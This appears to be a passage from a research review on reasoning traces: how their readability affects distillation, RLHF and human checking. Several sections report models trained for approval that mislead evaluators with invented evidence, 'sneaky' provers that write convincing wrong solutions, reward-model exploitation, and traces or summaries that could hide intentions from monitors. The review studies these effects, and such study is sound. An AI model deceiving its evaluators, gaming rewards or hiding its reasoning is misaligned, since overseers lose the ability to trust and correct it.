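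The most obvious difference between R1's raw traces and the algorithmic traces is length. R1's trace for the question about Stine Bosse runs to more than 200 words, while students trained on algorithmic traces wrote about 45 words per trace. A student that learns to write long traces also does more computation before it answers. Raw traces show R1 exploring options, including those it rejects, but a student trained on algorithmic traces has to name the relation between the events before it has compared any dates. R1's conversational wording may also be closer to what the students would write themselves than the program's template is.

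The questions may also have differed. The researchers kept R1's traces only for questions it answered correctly, and made the summaries and explanations from those traces. The algorithmic traces did not need this filter.

A controlled comparison would vary only the clarity of the reasoning traces. Both versions would have the same questions, answers, facts, steps (including dead ends) and length, with equal computation in training and testing. The comparison would also check that the student model assigns both versions equal probability, as a measure of how close they are to its own style. People would rate the same traces that the student trains on. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to meet all of these conditions, but several meet some.

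### Shortening the traces

For *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 280,000 correct reasoning traces from each of two large teachers. Two other models rewrote and shortened the traces to an average of 9 to 21 percent of their original length, keeping the essential steps. Raw traces produced a more accurate student than rewritten ones in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method tested. For example, the student Qwen3.5-9B scored 86.6 percent after full fine-tuning on a Qwen teacher's raw traces, compared with 83.4 and 81.7 percent for the two sets of rewrites.

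These figures fit the results from CoTemp QA, but the raw traces again had the advantage of length. They contained three to eight times as many training tokens, and students trained on them wrote much longer traces when tested. To control for training length, Griot and colleagues truncated one teacher's raw traces to the length of the shorter rewrites. Llama-3.1-8B students trained on the rewrites did clearly better than those trained on the truncated traces. For the two largest students, the truncated traces were competitive with the shorter rewrites but no better than the longer ones.

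At equal length, a concise rewrite was often better training material than a piece of the original monologue. If rambling text were useful in itself, we would expect the opposite. The control is somewhat unfair to raw traces because cutting them off removes the end of the reasoning. Nobody rated how readable the versions were, either. Still, the advantage of complete raw traces probably comes from the steps they contain and the extra computation, not from their lack of clarity.

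The results by subject support this. Rewriting hurt the three larger students most in medicine, where it lowered their scores by 4.7 to 8.5 points when they were fully fine-tuned on the Qwen teacher's traces. Griot and colleagues suggest that medical traces contain many facts, such as drug names and dosages, so shortening them removes information the student needs. In mathematics, rewriting raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 67.1 percent to as much as 70.2 percent. After training on raw traces, this student often reached the 8,192-token limit before giving an answer.

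Models that operate websites also benefit from complete reasoning. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), student models completed 41.5 percent of WebArena tasks after training with the teacher's reasoning, and 33.6 percent after training without it. Giving the teacher a larger reasoning budget lowered the students' success rate to 24.4 percent. The teacher's visible traces did not get longer, and the researchers suspect that it did more of its reasoning out of sight and wrote only a summary. If so, the students had less of the actual reasoning to imitate.

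### Changing the wording

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, come closer to changing style while keeping content fixed. They had Gemma-2-27B reword human-written solutions to mathematics problems, with instructions to keep them correct and add no new details. They then trained two smaller Gemma models on the original solutions, the reworded ones, and solutions that the 27B model had written itself. The table shows each student's best accuracy during training on 500 problems from the MATH dataset:

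| Training solutions | Gemma-2-2B (%) | Gemma-2-9B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 17 | 30 |
| Human-written, reworded by the model | 20 | 37 |
| Model-written, correct answer | 23 | 34 |
| Model-written, wrong answer | 19 | 32 |

Rewording helped both students. It also helped on Python programming problems, where Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 28 to 46 percent. Chandra and colleagues attribute the gains to students learning more easily from text that resembles their own. As evidence, they report that perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, fell from 3.996 to 3.873 after rewording. That is a small change for such gains, and the 27B model may also have filled in missing steps despite its instructions.

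The experiment shows that wording can affect training value even when the content stays roughly the same. It is not evidence that readability and training value conflict, because nobody rated the two versions, and the reworded solutions may well have been easier for people to follow too.

Other recent work also suggests that students learn better from familiar text. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that a model learned more from its own traces than from those of DeepSeek R1, although R1 was stronger. In *TraceForge* (2026), researchers trained a generator to take a teacher's answers and write traces for them in the style of the student's model family. They acknowledge that their comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of style.

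*Beyond the Answer* (2026) points out that familiar wording can carry an incorrect step, and that a valid argument can be too hard for a particular student to learn from. A rater who judges only the argument will miss that difficulty. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a test that might detect it, in which a weaker model has to continue a partial trace. The test could partly replace raters in large experiments, though text that a weaker model can continue isn't necessarily clear to a person.

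### Training on incorrect traces

If students learn mainly from the facts and steps in a trace, false traces should make them worse. Bhambri and colleagues tested this in the companion paper by pairing correct answers with traces that named the wrong kind of relation and quoted the wrong facts. They also trained students on answers alone, the no-rationale baseline that the comparison of four trace types lacks. Besides CoTemp QA, they used MARCO, which contains real search queries with long passages, and bAbI, a set of simple reasoning exercises. The table shows accuracy after each kind of training:

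| Dataset and student | Answers only (%) | Correct traces (%) | Incorrect traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

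Training on incorrect traces gave better results than training on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons. But correct traces gave worse results than no traces in five of the seven, so there was little benefit that errors could have removed. The exception is Qwen's large gain on MARCO, most of which remained when the traces were incorrect. However, Qwen scored only 3.4 percent there after training on answers alone, compared with Llama's 33.4. The gap is so large that something other than missing reasoning, such as the format of Qwen's answers, may explain its low score.

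Bhambri and colleagues suggest that students learn the structure of a trace and ignore its meaning. Each student may also learn how much to rely on the trace. A student trained on traces where the quoted fact always contains the answer can learn to copy from that fact, and then it answers incorrectly when it quotes the wrong one. A student trained on traces where the quoted fact is always wrong has to get the answer from the question. In the study by Kunz and colleagues, BERT similarly relied too much on human explanations.

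The researchers also report that correct traces and correct answers were statistically independent. But they tested this only on students trained with incorrect traces, and that training had already broken the link between the two. A non-significant result doesn't prove independence, and one of the two test values (2.93) was fairly close to the significance threshold (3.84). The measure of trace accuracy may also give credit for partial matches, since students trained to quote wrong facts on CoTemp QA still scored 57 to 75 percent for quoting the right ones.

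Chandra and colleagues studied a different kind of error, using traces in which a model tried to solve the problem but reached a wrong answer. Student models trained on these traces did better than those trained on correct human solutions, both on MATH, as the table above shows, and on school word problems. On the word problems, Gemma-2-2B scored 40 percent after training on the traces and 29 percent after training on human solutions.

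In a sample of Gemma-2-27B traces, six of ten with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of ten with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. In one of the flawed traces, the model counted the ways to choose a course programme, included impossible cases, and reached the correct total of 9 by luck. Most distillation projects check only the final answer, so they would keep that trace and discard a good argument with an arithmetic error.

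Thoroughly false reasoning did harm student models. The researchers had Gemma write traces with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with its correct traces in increasing proportions. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH fell from 23 percent with no flawed traces to 18 percent when a quarter were flawed, 14 percent when half were and 8 percent when all were. Before fine-tuning, it scored 12 percent. Judging by the student's loss at the start of training, all the mixtures were about equally close to its own style, so the drop in accuracy must have come from the content.

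### Accuracy and reliability across tasks

A student model can also reason badly after training on sound rationales. Zhu and colleagues found that training rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of 18 tasks. They asked GPT-4o to check 360 of these rationales, and it judged 359 helpful. A person who reviewed the remaining one disagreed with GPT-4o's verdict.

The researchers then replaced the rationales with blank sequences of the same length on three tasks. Accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone, so the content of the rationales had lowered accuracy, not the added length or computation.

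They also examined 100 questions that a student trained on rationales got wrong and a student trained on answers got right. The first student's rationale was illogical in 57 cases, off topic in 18, and a restatement of the question in 23. One task was to classify the topic of "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?" The student's rationale was that the question was about a position in baseball, and so about an entity, but the dataset's answer is "human beings". A student can evidently learn to produce text that looks like a helpful rationale without learning to reason that way.

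Rationales did more for reliability than for accuracy. Zhu and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sampled ten answers per question and took the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. After sorting the questions into groups by confidence, they calculated the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

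Here $n_m$ is the number of questions in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. A model that is 90 percent confident on every question but right on only 60 percent has an error of 0.3. On the five tasks with the largest improvements, the average error was 0.506 after training on answers alone and 0.059 after training with rationales. Calibration was better with rationales on 12 of the 18 tasks.

Changes in calibration and accuracy were almost perfectly correlated across tasks (0.97). Zhu and colleagues attribute this to task difficulty, since rationales tend to help more on harder tasks. Part of the correlation may also come from how calibration is measured. A model whose ten samples agree on every question has a confidence of 100 percent, so its calibration error equals the share of questions it gets wrong, and any gain in accuracy reduces that error by the same amount. A student that writes a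 rationale first also has more opportunities to vary between samples, which lowers its confidence. Calibration did improve by this measure, but that doesn't establish that the rationales contain a better account of the model's uncertainty.

### Whether traces explain answers

Kambhampati co-authored both papers on CoTemp QA. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) draw a broader conclusion from such experiments, arguing that people should stop treating the text before a model's answer as a record of its thinking. They accept that producing this text improves accuracy, but they object to the assumption that users can tell from its meaning how the model reached the answer or whether to trust it.

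Kambhampati and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from mazes. They trained models from scratch on mazes, traces of the steps that a standard search algorithm called A* takes to solve them, and the resulting paths. A program can check every step of these traces, which is impossible for R1's prose. The models often found a correct path after an invalid trace. The group then paired each maze with the trace for a different maze. Models trained entirely on these swapped traces were about as accurate as those trained on correct ones, and accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed the two. The group infers that a consistent pattern in the traces may matter more than their meaning.

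They suggest that the text works as an addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, the model learns to write some text $A$ such that

$$P(\text{the model solves } T \text{ from } T + A) > P(\text{the model solves } T \text{ from } T \text{ alone})$$

$A$ can meet this condition without making sense to a person. For example, strings of apparent gibberish can make a model ignore its safety training, so text can strongly affect a model without meaning anything to a reader. The group presents this idea as speculative.

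Kambhampati and colleagues discuss several other researchers who find traces informative. R1's developers treated the word "aha" in its traces as a sign of sudden insight. Marjanović and colleagues looked for links between particular kinds of passage and correct answers. De Varda and colleagues compared trace length with the effort people put into the same problems. Kambhampati and colleagues respond that analyses of passages are often qualitative and don't connect the text to the result. They also point out that models trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long traces for empty mazes, which need almost no search.

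The disagreement matters most for safety monitoring. Korbak and colleagues have asked developers to keep traces readable so that people can watch for misbehaviour, and describe this as a fragile opportunity. Kambhampati and colleagues read "fragile" as a concession that the connection between trace and answer is unreliable. But a trace can be useful for monitoring without being a complete explanation. If a model writes out a plan to cheat and then cheats, the trace gave monitors a warning even if it left out much of the computation.

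The maze experiments show that a trace can help without being meaningful, but in models that have learned from human language, the content of a trace often does affect the answer. Gemma became less accurate as the share of nonsense in its training traces grew, and accuracy fell sharply when Yang and colleagues inserted wrong solutions into reasoning traces. Ye and Durrett found that explanations true to the source text more often accompanied correct answers.

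None of this shows that a trace is a faithful report, since a model can depend on some of what it writes and still leave out what decided the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that traces may sometimes have an interpretable meaning, but that users can't count on it. They recommend checking the answer itself, with a separate program where possible, because a plausible trace can make people more willing to accept a wrong answer.

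## Experiments that train models for human approval or readability

Developers also use ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of outputs, and a separate reward model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the language model to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, the language model can score higher by writing wrong answers of that kind.

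A mismatch that looks small in a survey can grow under this pressure. Suppose that the ratings of a model's rationales and their true quality both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of $\rho$. Suppose also that training only picks the best-rated of $n$ rationales. If the winner's rating is on average $e_n$ standard deviations above the mean, its quality is on average only $\rho\, e_n$ above the mean, which leaves a gap of

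$$(1-\rho)\,e_n$$

If ratings and quality have a correlation of 0.3, the better-rated of two rationales is 0.56 standard deviations above average in rating and 0.17 in quality. The best-rated of 100 is 2.51 standard deviations above average in rating but only 0.75 in quality, so the gap grows from 0.39 to 1.76.

Quality still rises in this calculation because the best rationale is picked from a fixed set. Training, however, can create new kinds of rationale. For example, a rater might reasonably trust a rationale that cites a statistic, since most people who cite one have looked it up. Once training rewards citing statistics, a model may start inventing them, and then they no longer indicate quality.

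### Higher approval without better answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real evaluators. They distinguish three rewards:

- $R^*$ is true correctness.
- $R^{\text{human}}$ is the verdict of a person with limited time.
- $R^{\text{train}}$ is an automatic stand-in for that verdict. It supplies the reward during training, because asking a person about every output would cost too much.

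They expected $R^{\text{train}}$ to share people's weaknesses, so a model that learned to exploit it would also gain people's approval without doing any better on $R^*$.

One task was answering questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset. The researchers kept two choices per question, the right one and the most tempting wrong one, and Llama-2-7B picked one and wrote a rationale arguing for it. The other task was programming, with Deepseek-Coder-7B writing solutions to problems from the APPS dataset. A solution counted as correct if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

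For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments for an answer (the "task-specific" reward) and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded a solution if it passed the two easiest tests, which imitates the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness.

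The researchers then sampled 250 questions from each dataset and collected verdicts on the outputs from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each argument, with access to the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The readers earned \$3 for a correct verdict and \$1.50 for a wrong one, and the students' bonuses also rewarded correct verdicts. The evaluators did not know which model had written each output.

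| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after (%) | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column compares the same questions before and after training, using only those the model got wrong both times. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than random guessing. Approval rose by only 6.0 points in that setting while acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points, so evaluators probably also accepted fewer of the right answers.

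Carelessness doesn't explain the errors, since the readers used their full three minutes for both models and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds versus 540). Depending on the setting, between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained than before.

Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the evaluators' comments suggest that the trained version did so more convincingly. On a question about open-access publishing, the original model argued in general terms for the wrong answer. The trained model supported the same answer with an invented passage full of figures for the British and Australian economies, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. The original model also sometimes began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other, which alerted evaluators to a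 problem. The trained model's arguments were more consistent.

In programming, approval rose even though the code became harder to read. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running a few tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the dataset's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3 percent of those tests, but its code was clearly laid out and the evaluator found the fault.

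In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report training the models on true correctness instead. On 160 of the questions, correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. The reward for question answering did not depend on the argument, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure, which counted as disapproval.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found a serious flaw that the original paper doesn't mention (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). During training, the code cut each story off after about 480 tokens. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two choices and the argument, but not the story.

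Under those conditions, the reward could depend on whether the argument sounded correct but hardly on whether the answer was. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98 percent of the time and defending whatever answer that letter stood for.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena setting but gave both models the full story. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. When they kept the new model but removed the stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of model and the order of reasoning also mattered.

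An extended version, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team, who argue that common training software cuts texts short and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. Chandna and colleagues answer that judges in the earlier studies cited as precedent had other ways to check an argument, and that the original paper presents its set-up as standard practice.

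The criticism is convincing on its main point, that the experiment is weak evidence that RLHF normally makes models more misleading, because a competent developer would give the reward model the text it needs. But the rerun covered only one of the three settings and had no human evaluators, so it can't show whether people would have judged the repaired model's answers more accurately. In the programming setting, the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense solutions. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

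The original verdicts are also still evidence of how people judge rationales. The evaluators had the whole passage, a financial incentive to be right and three minutes, yet they accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers. The reward model did not have the passage, which made it an extreme case of a rater who doesn't check the facts. Optimizing against it produced rationales that fooled people who could have checked.

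*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern from another RLHF experiment. After training, more than 80 percent of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48 percent increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). These results measure misleading language rather than wrong answers, so they support the account of how approval rises but don't show that task performance stayed the same.

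### Correct answers that are hard to check

Training for correctness alone can make solutions less readable. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school word problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, many solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

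In OpenAI's *Prover-verifier games improve legibility*, contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a model's solution was correct. They judged early solutions reliably but became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on, making nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions. The decline was steepest for problems the model itself couldn't solve reliably, where a check matters most.

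Part of the decline may come from length, since a contractor with 45 seconds may not reach the end of a long solution. Harder problems may also have contributed. The researchers used only problems for which a model had produced both right and wrong solutions, and a model stops failing the easy ones as it improves.

### Training for checkability

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to make solutions easier to check by training the large model (the "prover") against a much smaller one (the "verifier"). They define solutions as checkable if the verifier accepts the prover's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect one, including those from a prover trying to deceive it.

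Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. In the second, the prover learns two roles, which its prompt assigns at random. In the "helpful" role, it learns to write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role, it learns to write incorrect solutions that also score highly. The next round starts with a new verifier, which learns from the sneaky solutions as well.

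For the helpful role, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} +V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer is right} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer is wrong} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

where $V'$ is the verifier's score for the solution minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem. The sneaky role swaps "right" and "wrong". A correct solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average therefore gets −1, the same as an incorrect one. The prover gives up some credit for correctness in exchange for clarity.

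The sneaky solutions became more subtle over the rounds. An early one about a lemonade stand contains a rambling discussion of the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one works out the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. Every step is clear and in the right order, but the solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the characters buy four gallons instead of three.

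The helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for people to check. In the main study, 75 contractors gave 15,983 verdicts. By the end of training, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the model before any of this training, although the prover now solved many more problems. The training used no human ratings, and the researchers were surprised that making solutions clear to a small model also made them clear to people.

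Training for checkability reduced the prover's accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for the prover trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a "legibility tax".

It is uncertain how large the tax has to be. Kirchner and colleagues used one dataset of easy problems and didn't tune every setting. They also trained the same network to play both the helpful and sneaky roles, and its helpful accuracy dipped at the end of each round, possibly because it was learning to be sneaky at the same time. Training became unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover, while a verifier of equal size led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

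One variant in the same study rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, whether or not the answer was right. The prover learned to write solutions that the verifier scored highly, and its accuracy eventually fell below 20 percent. Retraining the verifier on these failures delayed the collapse, and some verifiers eventually withstood 8,000 training steps. The verifier was a small model, which is probably easier to fool than a person. Still, the collapse shows that a model can earn high approval with mostly wrong answers when its reward doesn't depend on correctness.

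### Keeping a reasoning trace in one language

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a milder form of this trade-off. DeepSeek trained a first version of the model, R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct answers and a basic format. R1-Zero became good at mathematics, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a reward for using one language:

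$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

A trace of 200 words with 180 in English would get a reward of 0.9 when English is the target. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. The traces mixed languages more and more without the reward but stayed consistent when it was used. Accuracy on mathematics was about the same, and accuracy on programming was slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted this "slight degradation" because people prefer the more readable traces.

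This is a small loss in performance for a narrow kind of readability. The formula counts words and doesn't measure whether the steps are clear or in a sensible order. DeepSeek reports no ratings of the two sets of traces, and in the study by Bhambri and colleagues, people found R1's traces hard to follow despite this training. It's also unclear how general this loss is, since Xie and colleagues found in 2025 that models were more accurate on logic problems when they did not mix languages.

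DeepSeek also published scores for each stage of R1's development. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. AlpacaEval uses a language model as a judge to estimate how often people would prefer a model's responses.

| Stage | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 24.7 |
| After training on readable examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
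| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 70.7 | 55.8 |
| After training on a wider range of examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 62.1 |
| R1, after reinforcement learning that included preferences | 79.8 | 71.5 | 87.6 |

The second row is a fresh copy of the base model, trained on a few thousand readable examples but not yet with reinforcement learning. Its lower AIME score (59.0, compared with 77.9 for R1-Zero) therefore doesn't show that readability reduced performance. The finished R1 did slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME and somewhat worse on GPQA.

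The last training stage is more informative. The preference score rose by 25.5 points, and accuracy on AIME and GPQA didn't fall. It probably helped that DeepSeek kept rewarding correct answers to reasoning problems throughout this stage and used the preference reward only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. The developers had found that longer use led the model to exploit flaws in the reward model. In one run, the preference reward kept rising while performance on programming competition problems fell. The preferences came from another DeepSeek model, not from people, but Wen and colleagues describe the same risk.

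### One model to solve and another to explain

When a model's reasoning is also its explanation, the same text has to lead the model to the right answer and let a reader check that answer. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using two models, one that reasons in whatever way makes it most accurate and another that turns the result into a clear solution. They think this could reduce or remove the legibility tax.

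Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a "solver", a version of Llama-2-7B, only to get the right answers to school word problems. They then froze it and trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions. The translator played a game like the one in the earlier study, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the verifier. In its honest role, the translator had to write a convincing solution that ended with the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

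| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before training | 9.6 |
| Solver | 57.0 |
| Solver and translator | 56.9 |
| Single model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy, as expected from a system designed to copy those answers. Kim and Lee did not use human judges to test whether the rewritten solutions were easier to check, so that question remains open. They looked at samples themselves and found that the solutions generally became shorter and better structured over the two rounds of training.

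The comparison with the single model probably exaggerates the advantage of separation. In the earlier study, training for checkability lowered accuracy by about 20 points, but here the single model scored almost 35 points below the solver. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single model wrote its solution without reasoning first, which could be another main cause of its poor accuracy. A fairer test would let it reason privately first, although it would then be close to a solver and translator in one model.

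The solver was wrong on 43 percent of the problems, and the translator still had to write a solution for each of those wrong answers. In the theoretical version of the game, the translator gets a higher reward for making a wrong answer more convincing, and the only check on this is how readily the verifier rejects wrong solutions. Under the reward used in practice, when the solver is wrong, a highly convincing solution gets a lower reward than one just above average, but a below-average solution gets the lowest. The translator therefore has little incentive to make errors visible. A human study should above all measure whether readers catch those errors more often in the rewritten solutions than in the solver's own.

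### Summaries in place of reasoning traces

Some products already separate the reasoning from what users read. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it hid the raw trace and showed users a model-written summary. DeepSeek's R1 ends its trace with a tidy solution, which DeepSeek calls the final summary. In training, DeepSeek scored only this summary for helpfulness, so that the preference reward would interfere less with the reasoning. It scored the whole response, including the trace, for harmful content.

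Bhambri and colleagues' results support this arrangement, since readers found summaries easier to follow and most student models learned best from raw traces. However, the translator's explanation may not reflect how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee call their translator "faithful" whenever its final answer matches the solver's, even if it has replaced every step of the solver's reasoning. If the solver reached the right total by making two errors that cancelled out, the translator could write a flawless derivation of the same total, and a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that the solver can be trusted with the next problem.

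Even an accurate summary leaves things out. In one training example that DeepSeek published, the trace contains an abandoned attempt at a geometric shortcut, a solution using calculus, and a check made because the result looks too simple. The solution after the trace contains only the calculus, which is what a student needs, but someone who wants to know how confident to be in the answer might learn more from the hesitation. More seriously, if a trace showed that a model had found the answer in a leaked file, a summary that described only the supporting calculation would hide the main reason for the answer.

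How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish between explaining how a model reached its answer and giving people a way to verify it, and argue that verification matters more when the stakes are high. For a mathematics problem, a valid proof is enough, wherever it came from. But many other answers, such as medical recommendations, have no proof that a reader can check line by line. Readers then have to rely partly on how the model reached the answer, and a separately written explanation is a poor guide to that.

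Separating the raw reasoning trace from the version raters see can also protect the trace. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's reasoning to look good may teach the model to hide its intentions. If raters see only a rewritten version, training puts less of this pressure on the raw trace, and people who monitor the model can still read it. Users who see only the rewritten version can't check the trace themselves.

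## Studies of people who use rationales to judge answers

People read rationales to work out an answer themselves or to decide whether to accept a model's answer. The evaluators who accepted more wrong answers after a model was trained for approval were doing the latter. If ratings predicted how well a rationale helps people with these tasks, they would be worth collecting even though they predict little about how much it helps a model.

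In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers answer a question, read a model's rationale and answer again. The rationales came from GPT-3 and two sizes of T5, and each accompanied the model's own answer, right or wrong. They took yes/no questions from StrategyQA and multiple-choice science questions from OpenBookQA, and left out CommonsenseQA because people already do better on it than the models did. Five people answered each question, and the researchers counted the majority answer.

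### Answering before and after a rationale

The researchers sorted the rationales into three categories:

- Useful: people were wrong before reading it and right afterwards.
- Not useful: people were wrong afterwards, whatever they had answered before.
- Unsure: people were right both times, so the rationale may or may not have contributed.

Joshi and colleagues have no separate category for misleading rationales. They loosely call the whole "not useful" group misleading, but that group also includes rationales that failed to correct a wrong answer. Strictly, a rationale misleads people only if they were right before seeing it and wrong afterwards. Because the categories don't separate these cases, readers can't tell from them whether the rationales changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

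These are the results on StrategyQA. The last column is the sum of the "useful" and "unsure" shares, which together cover every question that people answered correctly after reading.

| Model | Model's own accuracy (%) | Useful (%) | Not useful (%) | Unsure (%) | People right after reading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60.0 | 20.3 | 25.8 | 53.9 | 74.2 |
| T5-3B | 56.7 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 46.7 | 64.8 |
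| T5-Large | 67.0 | 15.1 | 44.1 | 40.8 | 55.9 |

T5-Large was the most accurate model and had the largest share of rationales that were not useful. People who read its rationales would have scored higher by copying its answers. On OpenBookQA, the most accurate configuration also had the largest "not useful" share (59.8 percent, compared with 54.2 percent for GPT-3). Three models are too few to establish a trend, and they differed in size and training. T5-Large was trained on the full dataset, while GPT-3 was given only six examples in its prompt.

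The "useful" shares are also hard to interpret alone. Someone who guessed at random both times on a yes/no question would go from wrong to right 25 percent of the time. The study has no group that answered twice without seeing a rationale, so some of the corrections may have had nothing to do with the rationale.

A rationale can lead people to the right answer by accident. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a movement of the 1920s. The rationale gave Capone's birth year as 1888 and placed the movement's beginning in the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early. People who read it switched to the right answer, "yes", because of the wrong date.

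### Whether accuracy or ratings predict human utility

Joshi and colleagues also checked, question by question, whether a model's correct answers came with more useful rationales. They used Theil's U:

$$U = \frac{H(X) - H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty (entropy) about which category a rationale belongs to, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty left after learning whether the model's answer was right. $U$ is 0 if learning this removes none of the uncertainty and 1 if it removes all of it. $U$ was 0.035 on StrategyQA and 0.022 on OpenBookQA, which the researchers describe as close to no correlation.

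That description is a little too strong, because $U$ is much smaller than an ordinary correlation for the same relationship. If both variables were evenly split yes/no questions, a $U$ of 0.035 would mean that knowing one answer lets you guess the other correctly 61 percent of the time instead of 50. GPT-3's value on StrategyQA, 0.111, would correspond to 69 percent. With three categories this is only a rough guide, but it suggests a weak relationship overall and a moderate one for GPT-3. For T5-Large, the value was 0.005.

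Some relationship is expected, since a rationale for a wrong answer should push people towards that answer. The relationship was nearly absent for T5-Large, which suggests that its rationales often failed to make a clear case for any answer. Raters found more invented and redundant material in them than in the other models' rationales. GPT-3's rationales stated the answer more openly, which helps readers when the answer is right.

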